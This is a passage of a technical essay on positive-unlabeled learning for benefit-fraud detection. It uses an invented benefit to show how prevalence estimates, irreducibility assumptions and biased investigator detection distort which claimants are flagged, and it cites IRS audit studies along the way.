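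How many cases this takes depends on how flexible the candidates are. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, d, the largest number of cases that the candidates can divide in every possible way. For savings limits, d is 1, because no limit can include the poorer of two claimants and exclude the richer. For rules that compare a weighted sum of 20 features with a limit, d is 21. Liu and colleagues proved that, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, d/ε confirmed cases and as many unlabeled ones are enough to keep the share of misclassified cases below ε. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, proved that no method can guarantee this with substantially fewer confirmed cases.

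With 20 features and an ε of 0.5%, d/ε is 4,200. A looser error target would be of little use when the category's prevalence is 5%, because labeling everyone lawful is wrong only 5% of the time.

By design, the rule favors rare categories. Suppose an agency has ten confirmed violators, all of whom opened a joint bank account in the past year. Among all claimants, 12,000 have a joint account and 900 opened one in the past year. Both categories include all ten violators, so the rule selects the smaller one. This inference is sound if the sample is fair, because if only half of all violators had new accounts, a sample of ten would contain only new accounts about once in a thousand times. But if investigators had checked only new accounts, the rule would limit the category to new accounts because of where they looked.

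This preference concerns how rare the category is, not how unusual a person's features are. The rule would include all 900 claimants even if they lived in completely ordinary households.

Liu and colleagues also covered data that no candidate category fits perfectly. The designer then chooses what share of the confirmed cases the category must contain, and again picks the candidate with the fewest unlabeled cases inside it. They found it hard to choose that share well and to search the candidates, so they used a heuristic, the spy technique, for their experiments on documents.

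### Confirmed cases alone

The rule needs unlabeled cases, except for simple categories such as savings limits. Those limits are nested, so the smallest one that fits the confirmed cases is obvious. Half-planes, which contain everything on one side of a straight line (for example, "income plus twice the savings exceeds a limit"), are not nested.

An artificial example shows the difficulty. Suppose two recorded features place claimants at 1,001 points around a circle. Half the claimants are lawful, and they are all at the same point. The other half are violators, spread evenly over the remaining 1,000 points. A straight line can separate any single point on a circle from the rest, so the violators all lie in one half-plane.

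Fifty confirmed cases reveal at most 50 of the violators' points. The lawful point is one of at least 951 others, and the confirmed cases can't be used to tell which. Treating all those points as lawful misses at least 95% of the violators, while treating them all as violations flags every lawful claimant. Collecting more confirmed cases doesn't solve the problem in general, because the circle could have any number of points. A handful of unlabeled cases would identify the lawful point, since about half of them would sit at one point where no confirmed violator does.

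Almost no interesting class of categories can be learned from confirmed cases alone, a result that Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, trace to Natarajan in 1987 and others soon afterward. Mansouri and Ben-David measure this obstacle with the claw number. Roughly, it is the number of points that the candidates can exclude from an arbitrarily large set, whichever points those are. If it is at least one, as for half-planes, confirmed cases alone are not enough, and learning also requires unlabeled cases, at least on the order of the claw number divided by ε.

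Unlabeled cases are just as valuable when the confirmed cases are lawful ones. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, studied this mirror image, in which a designer has examples of normal cases and an unlabeled mixture. They showed that the usual anomaly score, rarity among normal cases, is the best guide only if the abnormal cases are spread evenly over the features that normal cases have. With unlabeled data, one can instead rank cases by

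Pr(x) / Pr(x | y = 0) = (1 − α) + α × Pr(x | y = 1) / Pr(x | y = 0)

which rises with the likelihood ratio and therefore gives the correct order. In the invented benefit, unusual households are the rarest type among lawful claimants, at 3.6%, so the anomaly score puts them first. The new ratio is 1.36 for shared finances, 1.10 for unusual households and 0.96 for ordinary ones. Shared finances come first because more claimants have them than the lawful population alone would explain.

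### A reference population that is only similar

The guarantees for the fewest-unlabeled-cases rule assume that the unlabeled cases come from the same population in which the agency will use the category. In practice the two often differ. Lee and colleagues give the example of a hospital that has its own confirmed patients but compares them with nationwide records. Their answer is to require only that the reference population be "smooth", meaning that for every set S of possible features

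Pr(S) ≤ (1/σ) × Pr_R(S)^(1/q)

where Pr(S) is the share of the agency's own population with those features, Pr_R(S) is the share of the reference population, and σ and q are known constants. Nothing common in the agency's population may be almost absent from the reference. The reference may, however, contain many people unlike anyone the agency deals with.

Suppose the port city with 5,000 of the country's 100,000 claimants has a fair sample of its own violators but compares it with the national file. Any group's share of the city's claimants is at most 20 times its national share, so the condition holds with σ = 1/20 and q = 1.

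Lee and colleagues proved that every class of candidates with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable again under this condition. Learning takes on the order of d/(εσ)^(2q) cases, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For the port city, this is 400 times the number that the same formula gives for a perfect match. The result still requires that the features determine the category.

The plain rule can fail with such a reference. Suppose two candidates both contain every confirmed case in the city. The first also includes 1,000 lawful claimants who live there. The second includes no lawful claimants from the city, but it includes 3,000 people elsewhere whose circumstances never occur in the city. The rule picks the first because it contains fewer people from the national file.

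Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the rule about 1/ε times, each time keeping only the reference cases in the region where the previous round may have gone wrong. The final category is the overlap of the categories chosen in each round. It may not have the form of any single candidate, and they show that this is unavoidable. An agency could therefore get an accurate category that looks nothing like a statutory rule.

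A method that needs few cases can still take too long to run. For half-spaces, which extend half-planes to more than two features, the running time of earlier methods grew like the number of features raised to a power polynomial in 1/ε. In *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) reduced that power to the order of log(1/ε) when the reference population follows a multivariate bell curve. At an ε of 1%, 1/ε is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.6. They also proved that algorithms that use only averages estimated from the data cannot do fundamentally better.

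The method divides the population into thin regions and checks whether the confirmed cases in each follow the same bell curve as the reference. If they match it closely enough, the region can contain hardly any lawful cases, because removing a sizable lawful group would have distorted the curve.

### Why the data do not fix the prevalence

In the invented benefit the features don't settle the category, because every household type contains both violators and lawful claimants. The whole population is a mixture:

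Pr(x) = α × Pr(x | y = 1) + (1 − α) × Pr(x | y = 0)

The agency can estimate Pr(x) from all claimants and Pr(x | y = 1) from a fair sample of violators. It doesn't know α or what lawful claimants look like, and it has only one equation for these two unknowns.

The equation has many solutions. Suppose 5,000 of the claimants counted as lawful, in the same mix as the violators (840 from ordinary households, 3,600 with shared finances and 560 from unusual households), were in fact undetected violators. The prevalence would double to 10%, and if investigators found 2.5% of violations instead of 5%, the agency would expect exactly the same file. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) makes the general argument by moving an arbitrary share of cases from one side of the mixture to the other.

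All the countries in this table would produce the same 250 confirmed cases on average, divided in the same way between household types.

| Prevalence | Detection probability | Violation rate, ordinary | Violation rate, shared finances | Violation rate, unusual |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25% | 100% | 0.05% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.2% | 6% | 2.8% |
| 5% (the invented truth) | 5% | 1% | 30% | 14% |
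| 10% | 2.5% | 2% | 60% | 28% |
| 16.7% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 100% | 46.7% |

The order of the three household types is the same in every row. The lowest possible prevalence is 0.25%, at which the agency has already found every violator. The highest is 16.7%, at which no lawful claimants with shared finances remain to be counted as violators. In general, the highest prevalence consistent with the data is

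α_max = the smallest value of Pr(x) / Pr(x | y = 1)

For shared finances this ratio is 12%/72%, or 16.7%. It is 35.7% for unusual households and above one for ordinary households.

### Irreducibility

Mixture proportion estimation is the task of estimating α from these two samples. Since the data determine only the maximum possible α, most methods estimate that maximum and assume it equals the true prevalence. This assumption is correct when no share of the lawful cases is distributed exactly like the violations. Blanchard and colleagues stated this condition, which later papers call irreducibility.

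The invented benefit violates this condition. Among its 95,000 lawful claimants are 11,667, or 12.3%, whose household types occur in the same proportions as the violators'. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, give the resulting bias as

α_max = α + (1 − α) × β

where β is the largest such share. With an α of 5% and a β of 12.3%, the result is 16.7%. An agency that accepted this estimate would conclude that everyone with shared finances breaks the rules, although 8,400 of those 12,000 claimants are lawful.

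An equivalent condition is easier to apply to a legal rule. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) show in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* that the highest violation rate for any combination of features equals α/α_max. The estimate is therefore correct only if this rate is 100%, which means that some violations must have a combination of recorded features that no lawful conduct shares. In the invented benefit, the highest rate is 5%/16.7%, or 30%.

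A savings limit meets this condition if the agency has accurate bank records. An undeclared partner might meet it if the file included a tenancy agreement, signed by the claimant, describing the other tenant as her partner. Money laundering is unlikely to meet it with transaction records alone, because they don't show what the person knew. Irreducibility becomes less plausible as more of a rule's elements leave no evidence in the file.

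Researchers use several versions of the condition. The strictest is that violations and lawful cases never share the same features. A weaker one is an anchor set, a set of features that some violations have and no lawful case has. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (2016) extends this from sets to smooth functions of the features, under the name separability. The function has to stay near its lowest value for lawful cases and be clearly higher, on average, for violations. (Some papers use "separability" for the strictest condition instead.)

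Irreducibility can hold without an anchor set. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different averages, where the positives' curve is at least as wide as the negatives'. Every value is possible for both groups, but at one extreme the proportion of positives approaches 100%. Few cases lie at that extreme, so estimates may improve very slowly as data accumulate. Yao and colleagues note that the improvement can be arbitrarily slow under irreducibility alone, while an anchor set guarantees that the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

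An agency can't check irreducibility from its own file, because the check requires a sample of lawful cases. Zhu and colleagues describe applications outside enforcement where irreducibility probably fails. A seller who wants to predict what share of a population will buy a product has records of past buyers, but no combination of demographic facts makes a purchase certain. In nuclear monitoring, background radiation can include every energy the source of interest emits.

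#### What the estimators do

In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) proposed an estimator that makes the assumption easy to see. They train a classifier to separate confirmed from unlabeled cases and look at the cases with the highest scores. They then divide the share of unlabeled cases that fall in this top group by the share of confirmed cases that do. If the top group contains only positives, the result approaches the true proportion of positives among the unlabeled cases. A small group gives a noisy estimate and a large one is more likely to include negatives, so they choose the group's size to balance these risks.

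Garg and colleagues found nearly pure top groups in image data and good results on a range of image and text datasets. For the invented benefit, the top group would be the claimants with shared finances. Only 30% of them would be violators, so the estimate would again be about 16.7%. More data would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, say explicitly that different explanations fit equally well, and they choose the one that makes positives and negatives as different as possible. They also allow for cases wrongly confirmed as violations. This adds a second unknown and a second condition, that some kind of lawful conduct resembles no violation.

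Agencies and courts do make wrongful findings, which is a reason to consider this extension for enforcement. Applied to the invented benefit, however, its formulas give a prevalence of 13.8% and imply that about 43 of the 250 confirmed cases are mistakes. These include all 42 confirmed violators in ordinary households, who did break the rules. Violations are rarest in ordinary households, so the method gets the greatest contrast by treating those households as entirely lawful.

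### Prevalence estimates without irreducibility

If detection is fair and the samples are large, the prevalence in the invented benefit cannot exceed 16.7%. This maximum is still useful, provided the agency does not treat it as an estimate. To narrow the range further, the agency needs information from outside the file or an additional assumption.

Zhu and colleagues show that knowing the violation rate in a single group is enough:

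α = (violation rate in the group) × (group's share of all cases) / (group's share of violations)

Suppose the agency fully investigates 400 randomly chosen claimants with shared finances and finds that 30% have an undeclared partner. The prevalence is then 30% × 12%/72%, or 5%. Sampling error in these investigations alone gives a range of about 4.3% to 5.7%. The agency doesn't have to investigate anyone in the other groups, because SCAR links their violation rates to this one.

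Even a rough upper limit on the rate helps. If officials had good reason to believe that at most half of claimants with shared finances break the rules, the maximum prevalence would fall from 16.7% to 8.3%.

Yao and colleagues reduce the bias without outside information by moving some of the presumed lawful cases into the violations before estimating. In their illustration, where the true proportion is 0.5, ordinary methods give 0.7 and their method gives about 0.5. The method helps much less with the invented benefit. Moving the lawful claimants with shared finances into the violations lowers the estimate only to 13.4%, because the method counts all 8,400 of them as violators.

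Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, replace irreducibility with an assumption about how features relate to each other. Suppose having moved recently and having a joint account are unrelated among lawful claimants but tend to go together among violators. When the agency subtracts the correct share of violators from the population, the two features become unrelated, but if it subtracts too small a share, some of the connection remains. Sometimes a second share also makes the features unrelated, and the researchers then use another pair of measurements to choose between the two shares.

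Unlike irreducibility, this assumption can be refuted with data, and Hirose and colleagues provide statistical tests for it. But many facts about a household, such as age, income and type of home, are related to each other among lawful claimants too, so a benefit agency may struggle to find a suitable pair of them.

Another approach restricts the mathematical form of the difference between the two groups. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) does this with a fairly flexible form. It also notes that some earlier studies assume the prevalence is known, and that others add a condition such as an anchor set only afterward, to guarantee that their estimate is well defined.

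### How much an unknown prevalence can cost

Mansouri and Ben-David calculated how much worse a classifier can be if nobody knows the prevalence. They count a false accusation and a missed violation as one error each, and compare the classifier with the best candidate available. If the prevalence is unknown, no learning method can guarantee an error below

max(α, 1 − α) / min(α, 1 − α)

times the best achievable error, even with fair detection and unlimited data. At a prevalence of 5%, this factor is 95/5, or 19.

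The proof needs only one combination of features. Imagine two countries in which every claimant has an identical record, but 5% of claimants are violators in the first and 95% are in the second. The confirmed cases look the same in both countries, and so do the unlabeled cases, so any method must give the same answer in both. If it calls these claimants lawful, its error is 5% in the first country and 95% in the second. If it calls them violators, the errors are reversed. The best achievable error is 5% in both, so the method's error is 19 times the best achievable in one of them.

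Assuming that violations are a minority would improve the method a great deal, because the proof pairs a country of prevalence η with one of prevalence 1 − η, and only one of these can be below a half. Assuming that the best achievable error is 5% would not help, since this is true of both countries. Benefit agencies usually have good reason to believe that most claimants are lawful, so the factor of 19 is a poor guide to the risk they face.

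Some of the problem remains even then. In the invented benefit, the data are consistent with prevalences of both 5% and 16.7%. At 5%, no household type has a violation rate above one half, so the best yes-or-no classification flags nobody and has an error of 5%. Flagging everyone with shared finances would have an error of 9.8%. At 16.7%, flagging everyone with shared finances is best, with an error of 4.7%, while flagging nobody has an error of 16.7%. Whichever classification the agency chooses, its error will be at least about twice the minimum at one of the two prevalences.

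Mansouri and Ben-David also give a method that achieves their factor. It chooses the candidate that minimizes

(share of unlabeled cases inside) + γ × (share of confirmed cases outside)

which is the fewest-unlabeled-cases rule with a penalty in place of the requirement to include every confirmed case. If γ = 2α, this is the error identity without its constant, and the method comes as close as one likes to the best candidate. The number of cases needed is of the order of d/ε², compared with d/ε when the features settle the category. For 20 features and an ε of 1%, that is 210,000 instead of 2,100. If the prevalence is unknown, setting γ = 1 achieves the factor of max(α, 1 − α)/min(α, 1 − α).

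With large samples from the invented benefit, where the true prevalence is 5%, the method gives these results:

| Setting | Households flagged | Lawful claimants flagged | Violators missed | Error |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| γ = 0.1, from the true prevalence of 5% | None | 0 | 5,000 | 5% |
| γ = 0.33, from an estimate of 16.7% | Shared finances | 8,400 | 1,400 | 9.8% |
| γ = 1, no estimate | Shared finances and unusual | 11,840 | 840 | 12.7% |

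A rough estimate of prevalence is much better than none. If the agency estimates 6%, Mansouri and Ben-David's guarantee limits the error to 1.4 times the best achievable, and if it estimates 4%, to 1.67 times.

An agency that only needs to decide whom to investigate first can ignore the theorem, because it does not affect the ranking. The prevalence matters once the agency treats a score as a probability. If the agency suspended payments without an investigation whenever the estimated probability of a violation exceeded one half, it would suspend payments to all 12,000 claimants with shared finances using the estimated prevalence of 16.7%, but to none of them using the true prevalence.

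## Recovering the category when some violations are found more often than others

If investigators find some kinds of violation more easily than others, an agency may get even the ranking wrong. It can learn only the product e(x) × Pr(y = 1 | x) from its file, so a household type with few confirmed cases may contain few violators, or violators whom investigators seldom catch.

In the version of the invented benefit where unusual households attract investigators' attention, three different countries would produce the same 251 confirmed cases on average. Each cell below gives the violation rate times the detection probability.

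| Household type | Confirmed | True country | Equal detection | Factors exchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 21 | 1% × 2.5% | 0.7% × 3.5% | 2.5% × 1% |
| Shared finances | 90 | 30% × 2.5% | 21.4% × 3.5% | 2.5% × 30% |
| Unusual | 140 | 14% × 25% | 100% × 3.5% | 25% × 14% |
| Prevalence (invented figures) | | 5% | 7.2% | 3.4% |

Claimants with shared finances have the highest violation rate in the true country, the second highest under equal detection, and tie for the lowest when the factors are exchanged. Weng and Engelhard (2026) point out in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* that exchanging the two factors never changes how well a model fits. Multiplying one factor by a constant and dividing the other by it doesn't change the fit either.

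More data would not help, because a file with a hundred times as many claimants would still look the same in all three countries. Each household type's violation rate could be anything from its rate of confirmed cases to 100%, so the overall prevalence could be anything from 0.25% to 100%.

### What an estimator that assumes equal detection concludes

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes Elkan and Noto's simple method for estimating the label frequency c, which sets c so that the highest predicted violation rate becomes 100%. The highest score here is 0.035, for unusual households, so c is 3.5%. Dividing all three scores by 3.5% gives the country with equal detection, which has 600 violators in ordinary households, 2,571 with shared finances and 4,000 in unusual households, for an overall prevalence of 7.2%.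 Estimators based on the largest prevalence consistent with SCAR also give 7.2%.

The agency would conclude that all 4,000 unusual households break the rules, although 3,440 of them do not. The biased file yields a prevalence estimate closer to the true 5% than the 16.7% that such estimators give under fair detection, but it leads the agency to accuse a group with less than half the violation rate of the shared-finances group. An agency that judged its method by estimated prevalence would therefore prefer the biased file.

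### Known detection probabilities

If the agency knows e(x), it can correct the bias by counting each confirmed case as 1/e(x) violations. A case with a detection probability of 2.5% counts as 40 violations, 39 of them undetected, and one with a detection probability of 25% counts as four. The 21, 90 and 140 confirmed cases become 840, 3,600 and 560 violators, which are the true numbers.

Bekker and colleagues build this into training. Let δ₁ be the penalty for a given score if the case is a violation and δ₀ the penalty if it is lawful. Each unlabeled case counts as lawful. Each confirmed case counts as a violation with weight 1/e and also as a lawful case with the negative weight 1 − 1/e. A violation's expected contribution is then

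e × [(1/e) × δ₁ + (1 − 1/e) × δ₀] + (1 − e) × δ₀ = δ₁

which is what it would contribute if every label were correct. The negative weight cancels the penalties that undetected violations add by posing as lawful cases.

Large weights make the estimates noisy. One more confirmed case among claimants with shared finances adds 40 violators to the estimate, and chance would typically move the total of 3,600 up or down by about 380. Mistakes about e(x) also matter most where detection is rare, as *PUe* notes. If the agency believes it catches 1.5% of violators with shared finances instead of 2.5%, its estimate rises from 3,600 to 6,000. The same one-percentage-point mistake for unusual households, 24% instead of 25%, raises the estimate only from 560 to 583.

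An agency that only wants a ranking needs less information. It only needs to know, for example, that investigators are ten times as likely to catch a violator in an unusual household as in an ordinary one.

An agency may not know even e(x). Bekker and Davis suggest that a hospital could know it from a protocol for deciding whom to test. An agency could know it too if it chose cases at random, with stated odds for each household type, and every investigation uncovered the truth. But many confirmed cases begin with a tip-off, and nobody knows the odds that a neighbor will call. Nor can the agency use the share of all claimants it investigates in place of e(x), because investigators who act on suspicion reach violators more often than lawful claimants with the same recorded features.

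Investigations also miss violations. An agency can measure some of what they miss by examining the same cases again, but not what both examinations miss. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, describes a 1976 study by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. After standard audits, other examiners rechecked some of the returns using information records that auditors did not normally have, and found considerably more evasion. The IRS used this and other studies to set multipliers for different kinds of income and deductions, ranging from 1.0, where audits caught everything, to 3.28, where they caught about 30%.

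### Features that investigators did not use

When nobody knows the detection probabilities, Bekker and colleagues assume that they depend on only some of the recorded features. The agency groups records that are alike in those features. Within each group, every violation has the same detection probability, so SCAR holds and the agency can use the methods designed for it.

But SCAR alone does not determine how many violations a group contains. Each group must also meet a condition such as irreducibility. Bekker and Davis use a version they call local certainty, which requires every group to have some combination of features for which a violation is certain.

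The invented benefit shows how large the error can be when this second condition fails. Suppose the agency correctly believes that detection depends only on whether a household is unusual. It then puts ordinary households and those with shared finances in one group, and unusual households in another. This division gets the order within the first group right. But if the agency also assumes local certainty, it concludes that everyone with shared finances and everyone in an unusual household breaks the rules. It estimates 18,800 violators, or 18.8% of claimants, which is much further from the truth than the 7.2% it would get by wrongly assuming equal detection everywhere.

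Suppose instead that the file contained tenancy agreements naming a partner, and that 40 of the 560 violators in unusual households had signed one. If investigators had ignored the agreements, they would have confirmed about 10 of the 40, which gives the 25% detection probability for the whole group. But investigators who see such an agreement will normally open a case, so the feature that makes a violation certain is also likely to affect detection.

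An agency can sometimes rule this out. Bekker and colleagues mention features collected only after labeling. If the agency obtained the tenancy agreements this year, the agreements cannot have directly influenced last year's investigations. But investigators may have responded to something associated with an agreement, such as two names on a mailbox, and the file would not show it.

The number of groups is another obstacle, since ten yes-or-no features that might affect detection create 1,024 groups and there are only 251 confirmed cases. Bekker and colleagues therefore also train a model of violations and a model of detection together. They alternate between estimating how likely each unlabeled case is to be a violation and refitting both models to those estimates.

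Training them together does not remove the ambiguity. Bekker and Davis note that the data fit perfectly under the assumption that every violation is detected, so that the violation rate equals the share of confirmed cases. Their version of the method prevents this by lowering the estimated detection probabilities in every round, which favors explanations with more violations. *PUe* reports that the joint method can underestimate detection probabilities and that its own estimates cannot be completely unbiased.

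Weng and Engelhard tested how much the choice of features matters by simulating 4,000 patients with four features each. Two features determined whether a patient had a condition, and the other two determined how soon doctors diagnosed it. When the researchers gave the detection model only the two features that affected diagnosis, the method performed almost as well as a classifier trained on the true labels. When they gave the detection model all four, the method failed completely. The researchers knew from the start which features to use, but an agency would have to identify them from what it knows about how its investigators work.

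Diagnosis dates worked about as well in the basic simulation. A mixture cure model estimates both whether a condition will ever appear and how long it will take. If new diagnoses eventually stop, the remaining undiagnosed patients are presumably healthy. But if an agency stops finding new violations, there could equally be some left that its investigators never find.

Another possibility is to assume that the detection probability varies more smoothly with the features than the violation rate does, as Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang (2020) do in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process*. This assumption could suit a benefit with a savings limit of €16,000, since violations begin abruptly at the limit while investigators' interest may grow gradually with savings. The assumption would be wrong if an automatic alert picked out everyone above €20,000, because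 detection would then jump too. An agency can look up its own alerts, but it knows less about what prompts an investigator to look into a case.

### Comparing investigators

Some facts affect detection but not whether anyone broke the rules. The investigator's identity is one, provided the agency does not assign particular investigators to particular kinds of people. Economists developed this idea separately from PU learning, in work that includes *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990).

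Suppose two inspectors each visit 1,000 claimants chosen at random from the same population, and one finds 20 undeclared partners while the other finds 40. The second inspector is about twice as good at finding them, but we can't tell from these results how many she misses, so we don't know the violation rate. It is 4% if she finds all of them and 8% if she finds half.

Feinstein applied the method to IRS audits for 1982 and 1985, with one equation for how much tax people evade and another for the fraction that an examiner detects. In each year, 43 examiners had enough cases in the data for him to estimate their individual detection rates. Differences between examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers. On average, examiners found about half of the evasion. For 1982 this implied evasion of $47 billion among people who filed returns,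 close to the $46.2 billion the IRS estimated with its own multipliers.

The agreement is encouraging, but Feinstein warns that the relative rates are more reliable than the levels. The method in effect measures everyone against the best examiners, whose estimated detection rates ranged from about 75% to over 90% depending on the model. The model also estimated, implausibly, that examiners detected overstated deductions slightly less well than unreported income, although deductions leave a paper trail.

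An agency could make assignments unrelated to evasion by drawing lots, so this is one of the few assumptions here that it can bring about itself. Random assignment does not ensure that the best investigators find every violation, or that they find violations equally well in every type of household. If one inspector finds twice as many violators as another in every household type, that ratio would stay the same even if both were ten times better at spotting violators in unusual households. Comparing the two inspectors would therefore not reveal the bias.

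The assumption has large consequences in practice. The IRS used a technique called detection controlled estimation to adjust for undetected evasion. GAO reports that the adjustment raised the IRS estimate of tax lost to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, and that the IRS does not know whether the technique's estimates are too high or too low. In July 2025 the IRS told GAO that it was developing a new method with an outside group.

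### Confidence ratings on confirmed cases

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence*, break the tie by adding one number to each confirmed case, the probability that a case with its features is a violation. Since the agency can estimate the share of confirmed cases from its file, it can then calculate

e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | x) / Pr(y = 1 | x)

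at every confirmed case. A confirmed violator in an unusual household would have a rating of 14%, and 0.035/0.14 gives the correct detection probability of 25%.

The rating should be the percentage of claimants with the same recorded features who break the rules. An investigator who has just proved a violation might instead write 100%, meaning that this claimant certainly broke them. If every confirmed case in the invented benefit were rated 100%, the formula would imply that all 100,000 claimants were violators.

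Kumagai and colleagues prove that the ratings need not be accurate probabilities. They only need to put cases in the right order to produce the best ranking, so consistently overconfident ratings don't make it worse. But that order is most of what an agency with biased investigators lacks. The method is useful mainly for extending a correct order among the confirmed cases to other cases with many more combinations of features.

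In the main experiments, the ratings came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labeled cases, while the method had only 25 to 100 labeled positives. An agency with 10,000 conclusively investigated cases, chosen without bias, could train an ordinary classifier on them instead. On handwritten digits, the method ranked a positive above a negative 90% of the time with the ratings and 88% of the time with every rating set to 100%. On diabetes records it did so 73% of the time, compared with 74% for treating unlabeled cases as negative. When human annotators rated a set of photographs, most ratings were close to 100%, and using them gave no improvement.

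Kumagai and colleagues suggest that organizations may already have suitable ratings, such as the risk scores used to detect financial fraud. Using these scores would be circular if they came from the same biased file. The score would equal Pr(s = 1 | x), the formula would give a detection probability of 100% everywhere, and the biased ranking would stay the same. To know that its ratings are sound, an agency would need evidence from cases it chose in some other way.

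### Two populations with the same lawful cases

Hammoudeh and Lowd's method in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* allows the violations in the population of interest to look nothing like the confirmed ones. It requires two unlabeled samples, one from the population of interest and one whose violations the confirmed cases fairly represent. The lawful cases must have the same distribution in both samples, and the researchers must know the proportion of violations in each.

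The method first uses the confirmed cases to work out which cases in the first sample are probably lawful. It then subtracts that picture of lawful conduct from the second sample, and what remains should be the violations:

α₂ × Pr₂(x | y = 1) = Pr₂(x) − (1 − α₂) × Pr(x | y = 0)

where the subscript 2 marks the second sample. Suppose the agency had run a fair campaign in one region and learned that 3.6% of lawful claimants live in unusual households. Nationally, lawful claimants would then account for about 3,440 of the 4,000 unusual households, leaving 560 violators.

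Because violations are rare, a small difference between the two lawful populations produces a large error. If 4% of the region's lawful claimants lived in unusual households, the agency would count 3,800 lawful claimants in such households nationally and only 200 violators. If it had run the campaign in the port city, where 30% of claimants live in such households, the subtraction would give a negative number of violators. The agency would notice that error, but not the error from a smaller mismatch.

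Hammoudeh and Lowd consider tasks such as spam filtering, where spammers adapt quickly and legitimate mail changes slowly. A benefit agency has less reason to expect lawful claims to stay stable. If rents rose between the two samples and lawful claimants moved into shared houses, the method would attribute the increase in shared housing to violations. The score would then measure how much more common a living arrangement had become, which is a form of unusualness relative to the earlier population.

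The confirmed cases in the first sample must be fair, which is also hard for an agency with biased investigators to ensure. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest using a method designed for biased labels in that step, but such methods require the assumptions already discussed.

### Biased detection when the features settle the category

Bias matters much less when the recorded features determine whether a case is a violation. The fewest-unlabeled-cases rule still works because it does not depend on how often each kind of violation appears among the confirmed cases. One confirmed violator with savings of €17,000 shows that the limit is below €17,000, even if investigators seldom look at people with savings that low.

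Mansouri and Ben-David measure the bias with a weight ratio, r. In the notation used here it is

r = the smallest value of Pr(x | s = 1) / Pr(x | y = 1)

which also equals the lowest detection probability divided by the average one, c. If r is 0.1, some kind of violation is a tenth as common among confirmed cases as among all violations. They proved that the rule then needs about d/(rε) confirmed cases instead of d/ε, where d is the flexibility of the candidate categories and ε the tolerated share of errors. The number of unlabeled cases stays the same. They also proved that no method can guarantee success with substantially fewer confirmed cases.

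In the savings example, the rule missed one violator in 251 on average. It would miss about one in 25 if violators just above the limit were a tenth as common among the 250 confirmed cases as among all violators. Ten times as many confirmed cases would restore the original accuracy, and the agency would not have to estimate any detection probabilities.

The guarantee holds only if every confirmed case is of a kind that could occur among the agency's own claimants. Mansouri and Ben-David show that if the agency adds cases from abroad whose features no local claimant shares, even an r of one half is not enough, and the number of cases needed can grow with the number of possible feature combinations. Their remedy, which relies on further assumptions, is to discard confirmed cases that have no unlabeled case nearby.

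The theorem does not apply to the invented benefit, because household type does not determine who broke the rules. Although r is 2.5%/5%, or 0.5, twice as many confirmed cases would not solve the problem. All three types contain confirmed cases, so the only combination of types that includes every confirmed case is the whole population, and the rule would flag all 100,000 claimants.

Officials can't determine r from the file either. The three countries at the start have identical files, but r is 0.5 in the true one, 1 with equal detection and about 0.14 with the factors exchanged. Officials can more easily check whether the features determine the category, by comparing the legal elements with the contents of the file. But if the file contains every element in usable form, a program can simply apply the rule. The theorem is most useful when the deciding facts are present but hard to extract,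 for example in scanned contracts.

### Violations that nobody detects

If investigators never find some kind of violation, r is zero and no number of confirmed cases is enough. Mansouri and Ben-David give the extreme example of confirmed cases that are all identical, from which a classifier can learn nothing about the rest of the category. The fewest-unlabeled-cases rule would exclude an undetected kind whenever a smaller category without it fits the confirmed cases.

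Most of the other remedies fail for the same reason. Weighting confirmed cases by 1/e cannot help when there are no cases to weight, and Kumagai and colleagues require e(x) to be above zero for violations. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method can find a kind of violation that appears only in the second sample, but not one that was present and undetected in the first, because the method would have learned to treat that kind as lawful.

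Some violations can be found more often than others even when an authority audits people at random. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) find that random audits in the United States miss sophisticated evasion through offshore accounts and pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxed on the owners' own returns. Estimates based only on those audits therefore understate evasion by the people with the highest incomes.

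Adjusting for examiners' skill did not solve this. UNC's *New research suggests IRS underestimates tax evasion by wealthiest filers* explains that the traditional approach assumes either that adjusted audits uncover nearly all evasion or that they miss it equally across taxpayers. On that assumption, evasion appears to fall sharply within the top 0.5% of incomes. But if no examiner has ever found a scheme, doubling the detected amount still gives an estimate of zero. Guyton and colleagues discovered the gap using enforcement initiatives that had exposed some of the hidden evasion by other means.

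## Testing whether a system learned the category or unusualness

The standard way to test a classifier is to hold back some labeled cases during training and see how well it scores them. An agency can do this with its confirmed violations, but the cases it holds back came to light in the same way as the cases it trained on. Bekker and Davis express the problem in one equation:

Pr(x | s = 1) = (e(x) / c) × Pr(x | y = 1)

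The left side is how common the features x are among confirmed cases, and the last factor is how common they are among all violations. If investigators are five times as likely to find a violation with these features as an average violation, such cases are five times too common in both the training set and the test set.

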